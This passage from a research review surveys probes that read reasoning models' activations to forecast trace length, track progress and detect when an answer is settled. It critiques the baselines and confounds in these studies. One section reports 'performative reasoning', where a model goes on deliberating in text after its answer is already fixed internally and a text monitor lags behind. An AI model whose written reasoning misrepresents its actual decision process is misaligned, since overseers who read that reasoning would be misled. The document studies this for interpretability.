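| | Sheng and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
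|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | Distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and QwQ-32B | Qwen3-32B and a specially trained 7B model |
| Problems | One mathematics set with five levels | Twelve tasks, all with a fixed set of possible answers |
| Activations used for fitting | The token that opens the trace | A sample of 5–10% of tokens from the whole trace |
| Probe | Linear | Small nonlinear network |
| Target | Length of the trace | Length of the trace |

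The choice of training activations probably matters most. Xu and colleagues had at most 4,000 training problems per task and kept 5% of tokens from Qwen3-32B's traces. If they sampled evenly along each trace, their probe was trained on at most about 200 first-token examples per task, and nearly all its training data came from later tokens. At those tokens, position gives a lower bound on total length, since a trace that has reached token 5,000 must be at least that long. A probe can reduce its error considerably by learning to infer position, but this doesn't help at the first token. Sheng and colleagues trained their probe on MATH, which has 12,500 problems, and only at the position where they tested it.

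The correlation also depends on the tasks. Problems in MATH range from easy exercises to hard competition questions, so trace lengths vary widely. A probe with the same error in tokens gets a much lower correlation on a task where all traces are similar in length. Xu and colleagues also turned the mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions, so a model may spend part of its trace testing the options.

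The poor results may partly reflect how little of the probe's training data came from early positions, but this can't explain all of them, since the same probe did well on Parity and Subsum. Activations at the start of a trace most likely carry a coarse signal that can sort a broad mix of problems into shorter and longer ones, but not a reliable count of the steps ahead. Fitting a linear probe to first-token activations alone on all twelve tasks would test this directly.

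Xu and colleagues also probed for the final answer. On Parity, the length of the trace was predictable from the start but the answer became readable only at the end, which shows that a length forecast needs little knowledge of the solution. After the 7-billion-parameter model had counted every digit but the last, the probe still gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, no better than chance. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97.

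### What happens when the first token changes

If a model fixed the length of its reasoning before starting, a small change to the opening words should have little effect on that length. *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. Their traces nearly always open with one of four words. Those that open with "Okay" or "Alright" tend to be long, and those that open with "To" or "First" tend to be short. The difference persisted when the researchers imposed the opening word on every question, so the models' use of "Okay" for harder questions doesn't fully explain it.

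An opening word could affect length just by leading to different text. To rule this out, the researchers took the first 200 tokens of a finished trace, replaced only the first one, and let the model continue. The table gives the average number of tokens remaining after those 200 on school mathematics problems.

| Model | "Okay" or "Alright" kept | Changed to "To" | Changed to "First" |
|---|---|---|---|
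| Qwen, 1.5B | 1,461 | 419 | 525 |
| Qwen, 7B | 1,019 | 483 | 347 |
| Llama, 8B | 1,348 | 683 | 666 |

The reverse change lengthened the reasoning. In the smallest model, traces that opened with "To" or "First" had an average of 48 tokens left, and changing the opening to "Okay" raised that average to 510. The size of the effect depended on the task. On competition mathematics, changing a "short" opening to "Okay" raised the smallest model's remaining length from 266 tokens to 2,260. On programming problems, changing a "long" opening to a "short" one reduced the remaining length by only 5–13%.

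The edited text is slightly unnatural because the model wrote the 199 tokens after a different opening, but the models could still use it. When "To" replaced the original opening, accuracy in the smallest model fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%, while remaining length fell by 71%.

Liu and colleagues investigated how the opening word can have an effect so much later. At each position, they compared the model's next-token probabilities under the two openings, keeping all other text the same. The most sensitive tenth of positions accounted for 69–82% of the total difference. When they blocked attention from the sensitive positions to the first token, the gap in length between "First" and "Okay" traces shrank by 51–96%. The model evidently refers back to its opening word at a few points where the reasoning could take different directions. The researchers suggest that models learn in training which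 expressions go with long traces. All three models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so this may be specific to one family.

A probe at the end of the prompt gives the same forecast whether the trace then opens with "Okay" or "To", which limits its accuracy. The experiment is also evidence against a strong form of planning, in which the prompt's activations hold a target length that governs the reasoning. Later tokens can still access those activations through attention, so a model with such a plan should have returned towards the target length after the edit, but on school mathematics it did not. The prompt may still have a weaker influence, making long reasoning more or less likely before the opening word changes that probability.

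### "Plan", "difficulty estimate" or "forecast"

Planning a length requires a target, which models have when they are asked for a specific length. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models to write responses of a requested length, between 10 and 4,000 words. For Qwen2.5-7B, their measure of deviation from the requested length fell from 31.0 to 10.8. Probes at the first generated token could predict the response's length from about the tenth layer onwards, and did so best in the model with this training.

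Even here the probe may only be detecting the number in the prompt. The reason to call this planning is that the responses came out at about the right length. Zhang and colleagues also trained models only to count the words in text the models had written, and this hardly changed how well the models met a requested length. In the studies of reasoning traces, nobody requested a length and no experiment showed the models adjusting their reasoning to reach one, so the evidence doesn't establish that they plan the length of their reasoning.

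The probes may be reading an estimate of the question's difficulty rather than a planned length. *Fuel Gauge* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, argues that length is predictable from the prompt because reasoning models reason more deeply about harder questions. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, tested 60 models and could predict from the activations how hard people find mathematics competition problems, with a rank correlation of about 0.88.

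This is difficulty for people, which may differ from difficulty for the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on about 4,000 competition problems with recorded results from secondary school students. Probes read before the answer predicted human difficulty with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model with adjustable effort, the correlation with the model's own success fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. Part of that fall may be due to reduced variation in the model's success rate, since it solved more problems at high effort.

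The length of GPT-OSS-20B's traces followed how hard humans find a problem more closely than it followed the model's own chance of failing. The model wrote long traces for problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. If length probes mostly detect this human difficulty, they are detecting a property of the question that is also reflected in the model's training data. Much of this difficulty is in the wording, since a predictor using only the words of the problem scored 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty.

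The signal also does not seem to depend on training models to reason. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports that linear probes at the last prompt token decoded difficulty no better in reasoning models than in comparable models without that training. However, Lugoloobi and Russell found that the human-difficulty signal strengthened in one small model during reinforcement learning. Reasoning training may strengthen an existing signal, which would fit the "breadcrumbs" account of where such features come from.

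The signal still can't be only difficulty, because input length accounts for the predictions on Parity and a stated number accounts for them on the counting tasks. A decisive test would be whether a probe can predict length among problems of equal difficulty and similar wording. Until someone runs it, "forecast" is the most accurate word for what these probes extract, since it implies nothing about where the information comes from or whether the model uses it. The first-token experiment suggests that such a forecast can also be badly out of date one token into the trace.

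## Probes read during reasoning: how far along, and how much is left?

A forecast made at the end of the prompt can't reflect anything the model writes afterwards. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this limits accuracy in *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*. They sampled 200 responses to each of 300 chat prompts from Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off. Response lengths for the same prompt varied so much that no predictor using only the prompt could have had an average error below about 130 tokens, and their best one had an error of 168. Predicting again as the response unfolds gets around this limit.

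Uncertainty about the length shrinks on average as more tokens appear, but a particular token can increase it, contrary to Shi and colleagues' argument that it can only shrink. Suppose nine in ten answers to a question end near token 300, and the tenth rechecks its work and ends anywhere between tokens 600 and 3,000. Someone who sees "Wait" at token 290 can infer that the answer is probably being rechecked, and is then less certain of its length than before.

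Predictors that update their estimates in this way began as tools for scheduling work on servers. In *Don't Stop Me Now* (2024), a small classifier read an ordinary chat model's activations at every token, sorted the length into one of ten bins between 0 and 512 tokens, and combined the result with its previous estimate. Traces from reasoning models can be many times longer than 512 tokens.

### A progress bar from the last layer

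Eisenstadt and colleagues used least squares to fit a linear probe to predict reasoning progress from the last-layer activations of two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. They called the probe's weights the "thinking progress vector". They also used the vector for steering, but whether it can steer a model is a separate question from how well it predicts progress.

The sample was small. For each model and each of two mathematics sets, the researchers sampled five traces for each of 30 problems. They used about 24 of the problems to fit a vector with several thousand weights, and about six to test it. The traces contain many tokens, but tokens from the same trace resemble each other, as do traces for the same problem. An appendix gives a higher figure of 80 fitting problems for the competition set, which is still few.

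A small nonlinear network predicted progress no better than the linear probe. Predictions at single tokens were noisy, so the researchers smoothed them over recent tokens. They then tried a recurrent network, which processes the activations in order and keeps a running memory. It had a lower error than the linear probe. After training on competition problems, it also worked on school mathematics, with a slightly higher error. Its predictions rose smoothly from start to finish, but a recurrent network can count tokens, and a count also rises smoothly, so its lower error is weaker evidence about what the reasoning model represents.

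Drops in predicted progress are more informative, because a count never falls. In one combinatorics problem, the model found the answer with the counting principle, then started solving the problem again with the formula for permutations at token 665, and predicted progress dropped noticeably. Across the data, words such as "again", "hmm" and "wait" lowered the prediction most, while "right", "so" and "okay" raised it. The researchers say that drops often coincide with the model verifying its work, but they don't report how often.

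True progress never falls in a finished trace, so a drop at token 665 means the prediction was too high before it, too low after it, or both. The vector most likely tracks the stage of a solution, from setting up to concluding, and returns to an earlier stage when the model starts a new solution. The stage might be useful to a user, but it isn't the fraction of the trace that the model has written.

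### How well a clock can do

Eisenstadt and colleagues did not compare their vector with a predictor that uses only token position, so they cannot rule out the position confound, in which the probe only divides the position by a typical length.

It's possible to work out how accurate such a clock would be. Suppose the clock expects a certain length and the actual trace is longer or shorter by a factor of m. The clock shows 100% once it passes the length it expected. Averaged over the whole trace, its error is

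(1 − 1/m) / 2

| How far the expected length is off | Average error in progress |
|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.25 | 10 points |
| By a factor of 1.5 | 17 points |
| By a factor of 2 | 25 points |
| By a factor of 4 | 37.5 points |

Always answering "half done" gives an average error of 25 percentage points. A clock, which divides the current position by an expected length, has a smaller error whenever that length is within a factor of two of the actual length. This is easy to achieve when the traces in a collection have similar lengths. In an extreme case from *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, a clock using each task's median length estimated Qwen3-0.6B's progress on a set of logic and spatial puzzles to within one percentage point.

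Eisenstadt and colleagues offer some evidence against a simple clock. Their vector's test error was low for both short and long traces, whereas a clock that assumed the same length for every trace should do worse at the extremes. But activations also contain a rough forecast of trace length, based on the question, and a probe could use that forecast to adjust the clock for each problem.

### Ten buckets and very long traces

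The largest test of progress probes comes from *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, by Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard. They collected one trace for each of about 25,000 mathematics questions from three small reasoning models, and kept a tenth of the questions for testing. The probe assigns each token to one of ten equal stretches of the trace, called buckets. They left all traces above 16,000 tokens out of the fitting data to test whether the probe works on longer traces than it has seen. The table gives the results for a probe on a middle layer, which was the most accurate in all three models on the shorter traces.

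| Model | Accuracy, up to 16,000 tokens | Average error | Accuracy, longer traces | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 1.6 buckets | 13.1% | 3.0 buckets |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 1.4 buckets | 25.2% | 1.6 buckets |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 1.1 buckets | 21.2% | 2.0 buckets |

Guessing at random would be right 10% of the time. Every trace has a tenth of its tokens in each bucket, so always choosing a middle bucket gives an average error of 2.5. By that standard, the probes do well on shorter traces, but on long traces the DeepScaleR probe does worse than always choosing a middle bucket. A predictor that only counted tokens would fail in the same way. If it were set for 8,000-token traces, it would reach the last bucket at token 8,000 of a 30,000-token trace and stay there. The probes for the Qwen models kept some of their accuracy on long traces.

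The probes were most certain near the beginning and end of a trace. Position and closing phrases could explain this, since token 50 is almost always in the first tenth and a sentence that states the final answer is usually close to the end. The pattern also fits the idea that next-token training favors representing an approaching end over distinguishing parts of the middle.

These accuracies have no position-only baseline, and the researchers warn that their probes may partly reflect token position and expected length. In a second test, on traces from three other mathematics sets, they did compare the probes with a clock, which estimates progress by dividing the token position by the average length of the traces in the same set. The clock has some hindsight, because that average isn't known until the traces finish. Errors are in percentage points of progress.

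| Model and traces | Middle-layer probe | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, up to 16,000 tokens | 15.9 | 18.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, longer | 33.5 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, up to 16,000 tokens | 21.1 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, longer | 15.2 | 22.2 |

On the shorter traces, the probe outperforms the clock baseline by 2.6 points in both models, a small but real gain. On DeepScaleR's longer traces, both the probe and the clock do worse than always answering "half done".

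The probes' best result is on Qwen3-4B's longer traces, where the middle-layer probe had an error of 13.7 points and the clock had an error of 36.7. The clock is a weak baseline there because it uses an average dominated by shorter traces, so it reaches 100% long before the longer traces end. But the probe's error is also well below the 25 points from a fixed guess, so the probe must be using information that the clock lacks. This result comes from only 40 traces. On the much larger set of long traces in the first test, the same probe was off by about two buckets, or roughly 20 points.

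The researchers also gave the probe activations from the end of the prompt, which might contain a forecast of total length, but this did not consistently help. They suggest that the activation at the current token already contains most of the relevant information. That seems reasonable, since a probe that chooses between buckets can weigh position against a forecast of length, and should have improved if the current token's activation had lacked that forecast.

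### One prefix, several correct answers

Some of a probe's error is unavoidable. Suppose a model has written 500 tokens and the trace could continue in three equally likely ways.

| Tokens still to come | Total length | Progress at token 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 1,500 | 2,000 | 0.25 |
| 4,500 | 5,000 | 0.1 |

The activations at token 500 are the same in all three cases, so a probe must output the same value for all of them. The mean of the three progress values, 0.28, minimizes expected squared error, so the progress vector is trained to approximate it. The median, 0.25, minimizes expected absolute error. Dividing 500 by the expected total length of 2,667 tokens gives a third option, 0.19. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues define progress this last way, but they compute each label from the single continuation that the model generated.

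The three values also fall in three different buckets, so even a probe with the exact probabilities would predict the right one only a third of the time. An accuracy of 35.9% might therefore be close to the best possible or far below it, depending on how much the continuations vary.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues measured that variation. They took 500 traces from each model on a standard set of competition problems, cut each trace in six places, and sampled eight rollouts (continuations from a partial trace) at every cut. They then calculated the progress each rollout implied at the cut and compared it with the average over the eight. The typical difference was 2.7 points for Qwen3-4B, 5.9 for DeepScaleR and 6.5 for Qwen3-0.6B.

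These differences are much smaller than the probes' errors of 16 and 21 points in the two smaller models. Random variation in how the trace continues therefore can't explain most of the error, so either the activations lack a good estimate or the linear probes fail to extract it. The comparison is a little unfair to the probes because they were also tested on harder competition sets, where continuations may vary more.

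Late in a trace, measuring progress can also make a poor forecast of the remaining length look accurate. If a probe at token 9,500 predicts 1,000 remaining tokens when only 500 remain, its progress estimate is only about five percentage points too low.

### Counting the tokens that remain

Merzouk and colleagues used a probe to predict the number of remaining tokens directly from the activations of all layers at the current token. The probe gets no information about position except what those activations contain. The main alternative is to count down from the estimate made at the end of the prompt. The table shows average errors, in tokens, on two of their seven datasets.

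| Dataset and model | Constant guess | Countdown | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| School mathematics, Olmo-3-7B | 124.3 | 94.5 | 76.7 |
| School mathematics, Mistral-7B | 91.7 | 82.9 | 66.9 |
| Long reasoning problems, Llama-3.1-8B | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| Long reasoning problems, Olmo-3-7B | 219.0 | 191.8 | 196.0 |
| Long reasoning problems, Mistral-7B | 179.7 | 158.2 | 133.6 |

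Across all 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 cases, was within one token of it in two, and lost in five. Two of the losses were on the long reasoning problems, the dataset most like a reasoning model's work, though even there only answers that finished within 1,024 tokens counted.

Beating the countdown isn't quite enough to show that the probe follows the content. If a question's answers are either 100 or 300 tokens long, with equal probability, a prompt-end estimate of 200 makes the countdown predict 50 remaining tokens at token 150. But an answer still going at token 150 must be the long one, so it has 150 tokens left. A better countdown would correct for this without using the answer's content. Merzouk and colleagues did not test such a countdown, so some of the probe's advantage could come from making the same correction.

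The researchers tested whether their probes had just memorised the typical length of the fitting data. If so, a probe fitted on one dataset should fail on another. Probes fitted on natural-language questions beat the best constant guess for the new dataset in 29 of 44 pairings. Probes fitted on artificial counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28, probably because those tasks let a probe rely on the number in the prompt. Transfer was far from complete. A Llama probe fitted on the long reasoning problems had an average error of 108 tokens on school mathematics, compared with 70 for the constant guess.

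*OUTLETS* provides similar evidence from other data, including data from a reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. On a set of real conversations, its simplest predictor, a small nonlinear network that reads the model's activations, had an average error of 211 tokens at the end of the prompt and 158 during generation. The study doesn't report results for a countdown, but a countdown's error can't exceed that of the estimate it starts from. Here it would probably have been only a little below 211, so the readings during generation seem to add information beyond the initial estimate.

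The results for Llama-3.1-8B on the same conversations were the opposite. The network's error was 84.9 tokens at the end of the prompt and 90.4 during generation, so counting down from the first estimate would have worked better than reading the activations again at every token.

The full method in *OUTLETS* reduced the error for Qwen3-30B-A3B to 117 tokens. It uses a separate draft network, which processes the model's activations in sequence and learns to guess upcoming tokens so that the main model can generate text faster. Because the draft network does a good deal of computation of its own, its accuracy is a less direct measure of what the main model represents. The responses in this study were also at most 2,048 tokens long.

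### The jump at "Wait"

Unlike a countdown, the probe's estimate can rise when the model changes course. Merzouk and colleagues looked for such rises where a model wrote "Wait". Llama-3.1-8B never wrote the word in 1,313 school mathematics answers, so they used Qwen3-4B, which wrote it 55 times across 45 of its 1,287 answers.

At "Wait", the probe's estimate of remaining length rose by an average of 72.8 tokens from one token to the next. The average change was −0.7 at comparison tokens, which were at similar positions in answers where the probe had been similarly inaccurate. The estimate rose at 95% of the "Wait" tokens and 48% of the comparison tokens. Because the positions were similar, position alone can't explain the difference.

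The word "Wait" might itself explain the jump. It tends to appear when a lot of reasoning is left, so the probe may have learned to add about 70 tokens to its prediction whenever the word appears, even if the model has made no new estimate of how much work is left. The researchers point out this possibility. A probe on the word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, performed far worse than the full probe. Word identity therefore doesn't explain the full probe's overall accuracy, though it could still explain this jump.

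The researchers print one example token by token. The model states an answer, begins a new paragraph and writes "Wait". The estimate of tokens remaining is 6 five tokens before "Wait", 71 just before it and 277 at the word itself, then stays between 194 and 271 over the next six tokens. About 800 tokens actually remained throughout. If the rise were only a response to the current word, it would have vanished at the next token, though later tokens can also use the earlier "Wait" through attention.

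Merzouk and colleagues chose this example from the answers with the largest errors, and 53 of the 55 uses of "Wait" came from the worst quarter of answers, probably because a recheck makes an answer longer than could have been predicted. The jump is also of limited value to someone watching the trace, since in the printed example the large rise came with the word "Wait", which a reader could already see.

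Comparing uses of "Wait" that lead to long rechecks with uses that lead to short ones would test the alternative explanation. If the estimate rises more before the long rechecks, it must reflect more than the presence of the word. A second test would be to put "Wait" where it doesn't signal a change of course, as in a problem about "Wait times" at a clinic.

### Holding the clock still

The simplest control for position is to compare traces at the same token. At token 500, a probe that tracks only position makes the same prediction for every trace, whether it has 150 tokens left or 15,000. A probe that can rank these traces by how many tokens are left is using other information.

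That information might only be the difficulty of the question. Hard questions also make up a growing share of the traces still running at later positions, a selection effect that *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* describes. Researchers could control for difficulty by sampling many traces for one question and comparing them at the same token position. If the probe still predicted which traces would finish sooner, neither the position nor the question could explain its success. None of the three main studies reports this comparison. It would also need a baseline that predicts from the text written so far, because the activations might contain no useful information beyond that text.

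The rollouts from Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues could make the test more precise, because they include eight sampled endings for each of 3,000 partial traces per model. A probe currently has to match the length of a single ending. Using the average length of the eight endings instead would remove most of the random variation from the score.

Adding irrelevant text before the question would be another useful check. This moves every token of the trace to a later position in the model's input without changing how far through the trace it is. A probe that depends on absolute position would then give readings that are too high. The check would not detect a model that counts from the token that opens the trace.

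The position confound also applies to more elaborate patterns. *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models* (Rufail, Huang and colleagues) reports a pattern of activity that makes exactly one turn over a reasoning chain. The same comparisons would show whether the turn tracks progress through the reasoning or the number of tokens.

A more direct approach is to test cases where a count of answers and a place in the task lead to different behaviour. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) does this for a model that processes images and text. The model's task is to list letters from certain panels of an image. In one trial, it has written two letters, from panels 2 and 4. The researchers copied the activation at the comma after the second letter into another trial, where the relevant panels were 1, 2, 3 and 6. If the activation means "two answers done", the model should answer next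 from panel 3, the third relevant panel. If it means "done up to panel 4", the model should answer next from panel 6.

Both kinds of information were present, at different layers. When the researchers copied the activation at layers 13 to 18, the model behaved as if it held a count in 78–91% of cases. When they copied it at layer 20, the model behaved as if it held a place in the list in 98% of cases. In an ordinary trial the count and the place rise together, so a probe fitted to one could easily be mistaken for a probe of the other. An equivalent test for reasoning traces would swap activations between two solutions that reach the same stage after 200 and 800 tokens, then check whether the model continues according to the stage or the token count.

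## Probes for whether the answer is already settled

A reasoning model can reach the right answer, switch to a wrong one and then return to the right one. In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) asked Qwen3-4B for a trial answer at many points in one reasoning trace, for a pie-chart problem whose answer is 107 degrees. The model answered 107 at token 1,235, 106 at a later point, and 107 every time from token 1,573 onwards.

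| Question at token 1,235 | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the current answer right? | Yes |
| Is it the answer the model will finally give? | Yes |
| Will it stay the same from here on? | No |

Researchers have built probes for all three, but only the last one asks whether the answer is settled.

### Is the current answer right?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether a model's intermediate answers are correct. They split each reasoning trace wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new line of reasoning, then merged neighbouring stretches until each contained an intermediate answer. Another language model extracted that answer and compared it with the true one. The probe took the last-layer activation at the end of each stretch as input and output the probability that the answer was correct. Probes could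 be small nonlinear networks, but linear ones often did about as well.

They tested six models on three sets of mathematics problems and one of logic puzzles. Their main score was AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on the logic puzzles.

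Zhang and colleagues also emphasise that the probes are well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers rated at 80% are right. Expected calibration error measures this by sorting the predictions into bins by confidence:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf_b is the average confidence of all answers in the bin. The error was at most 0.10 in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and problem set, and 0.13 or 0.14 in the other three.

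However, a probe can have a low calibration error without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. About 77% of the Llama model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so a forecast of 0.77 for every answer would be almost perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, also depends on how well the forecasts separate right answers from wrong ones, and lower is better. On MATH, the constant forecast would score about 0.18, and the probe scored 0.14. On the logic puzzles, the equivalent constant forecast would score 0.25, and the probe scored 0.23. The probe therefore adds useful information on mathematics and very little on logic.

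Calibration was also worse on harder problems. The probe fitted on MATH still ranked answers to AIME problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.28. A confidence threshold set on MATH would therefore be unreliable on AIME.

The researchers then used the probe to stop the Llama model at the first answer it rated above a threshold. On MATH, a threshold of 0.85 reduced tokens by 24% and accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 reduced tokens by 19% with no loss of accuracy. When the model was instead stopped after a fixed number of intermediate answers, accuracy was about 5 points lower than with the probe for a similar reduction in tokens.

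Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but fail to use this information. The token savings show that the models keep reasoning past good stopping points, and that a probe can find those points. But the probe was trained on thousands of answers labelled right or wrong, and part of its success may come from recognising easy problems, where most answers are right. Comparing right and wrong answers within the same trace would test this. The text-only system from Min and colleagues saved a similar share of tokens, though on different models and problems, so the savings alone don't show that activations provide information beyond the text.

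### Which answer will the model give?

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied when a model's final answer becomes readable, whether or not it is correct. It tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on questions with four options. The MMLU-Redux questions cover 57 subjects and mainly require recall, while the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a harder part of GPQA, require several steps of reasoning.

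At each step of a trace, the researchers predicted the final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations so far. They also made the model give a trial answer, a method called forced answering. The third method used a monitor, another language model, which read the text so far and named the option the reasoning favoured, or abstained if there wasn't enough evidence.

An ordinary linear probe on a single token's activation was right only 32% of the time on MMLU-Redux, barely above chance. An attention probe, which combines the activations of all the tokens so far, reached 88%. It computes a weighted average

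z = Σₜ aₜhₜ

where hₜ is the activation at token t and the weights aₜ sum to 1. The probe learns which tokens deserve more weight and predicts the answer from z. When the researchers trained the same kind of probe on random labels, it was right 28% of the time, so its extra power doesn't explain its success. The information is evidently available at some tokens and absent at most others.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the monitor's and the probe's rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux, the easier set, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a much weaker contrast. The attention probes were trained only on MMLU-Redux questions,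 which could have hurt them on the harder set, but forced answering needs no training and showed the same pattern.

The researchers use the term "performative reasoning" for cases where a model keeps deliberating in writing after a probe can already read its answer with high confidence. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order". Before the reasoning began, the probe assigned more than 90% confidence to one option. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction hardly changed.

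The comparison with the monitor exaggerates what the activations reveal, because the researchers told the monitor not to work out the answer itself. Someone who knows some history could predict the model's answer to this question by answering it themselves. A monitor that could use its own knowledge would be a fairer baseline for easy questions.

### Belief at visible turning points

Boppana and colleagues used the same probe to ask whether visible turning points in the reasoning, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, accompany changes in the decoded answer. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above from start to finish. Those traces had 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the corresponding rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

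This is some evidence that backtracking reflects uncertainty and is not only a habit. But the claim in the paper's summary that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief is too strong, since they were still about half as common in the confident traces. Question difficulty could also explain the difference, as it could for late backtracks in wrong traces.

Individual turning points did not line up reliably with changes in the decoded answer. In DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the model was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift as in other ten-step stretches. This relationship disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the turning points seemed to come before the shifts, and the results varied substantially with window length. A probe reading is therefore a better guide to whether a trace is likely to contain reversals than to when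 one will happen.

One example does show a close match between the probe and the text. A question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 first reasoned with the rules of Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90%. At step 38 the model's reasoning turned to the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's reading changed. An early exit at 90% confidence would have returned the answer the model was about to abandon.

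Such losses were small when averaged over many questions. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 at 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the original accuracy.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the single sentence at which a model settles. They cut each trace after every sentence and took a trial answer. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer after sentence i, the sentence's contribution is

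Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

and the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest Δᵢ. Every trace has a largest value, so this definition alone doesn't show that anything abrupt happens. The evidence for a sharp change is that, in GPT-OSS-20B on competition mathematics, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence also stayed high after the boundary in all three of the models they tested.

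The position of the boundary depended mostly on the model. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13–23% of the trace and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%. Scalena and colleagues excluded every trace in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5, so these figures leave out the easiest questions.

To see whether the later text mattered, the researchers changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and discarded everything after it, the model kept its answer in 61% of cases. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95%. The comparison is uneven because the second version still contained the whole original derivation. When they altered half of the later numbers, the answer changed in 28% of cases. The text after the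 boundary evidently still affects the answer, even if it usually confirms what came before.

Locating the boundary this way requires generating an extra answer after every sentence, so Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to locate it from activations. For each sentence, the probe predicts whether the model has no confident answer, has one it will later drop, or has its final one. The probe pools recent sentences by attention and includes a nonlinear step, although they describe the result as linear decoding. It signals a stop after classifying two sentences in a row as having the final answer. The table shows its results on the kind of mathematics problems it was trained on.

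| Model | Boundary found | Stopped too early | Never stopped | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92% | 6% | 0% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62% | 16% | 25% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 2% | 0% | 48% |

The probe stopped exactly at the boundary in 27% of GPT-OSS-20B's traces and 4% of Qwen3-14B's. It usually stopped later. On unfamiliar problem sets, it stopped too early in up to 21% of traces.

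Those early stops can lower accuracy. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe saved 25% of tokens on AIME problems, 35% on GPQA-Diamond and only 6% on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, yet accuracy on the puzzles fell from 97% to 86%. The probe still did better than cutting every trace at the same fraction of its length, the only stopping rule the researchers compared it with.

Other results suggest that some of the signal is general. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports strong results from a single probe, used across tasks, that detects when more reasoning is unlikely to change the answer. In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) used mathematics, science and programming problems to train a detector for the point where the final answer first appears. The detector shortened traces by 14–55% on average, but it contains a whole extra layer copied from the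 model, so it can do substantial computation of its own.

### Why a settled model goes on

If a model used information about whether its answer was settled, the end-of-thinking token should become more likely once it was.

In *SyncThink*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tracked how the end-of-thinking token ranked among all the tokens in the vocabulary, using distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on BBH, a collection of hard logic and symbolic tasks. When they cut the traces short at different points, accuracy levelled off about 60% of the way through, but the end-of-thinking token still ranked around 1,000th there. They call this "cognitive lag". Grammar explains part of it, because the ranks were measured at every position in the trace, including mid-sentence, where a model is unlikely to stop.

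Li and colleagues' own stopping rule also says less about the signal than it seems to. It used 656 tokens on average instead of 2,141, with slightly higher accuracy. It ends the trace when the token's rank falls below

t · exp(−0.8H)

where t is the number of tokens so far and H measures uncertainty about the next token. At token 600, if the next token is almost certain, a rank of 600th is enough to stop. The threshold loosens with every token up to a limit, so the rule works partly as a clock.

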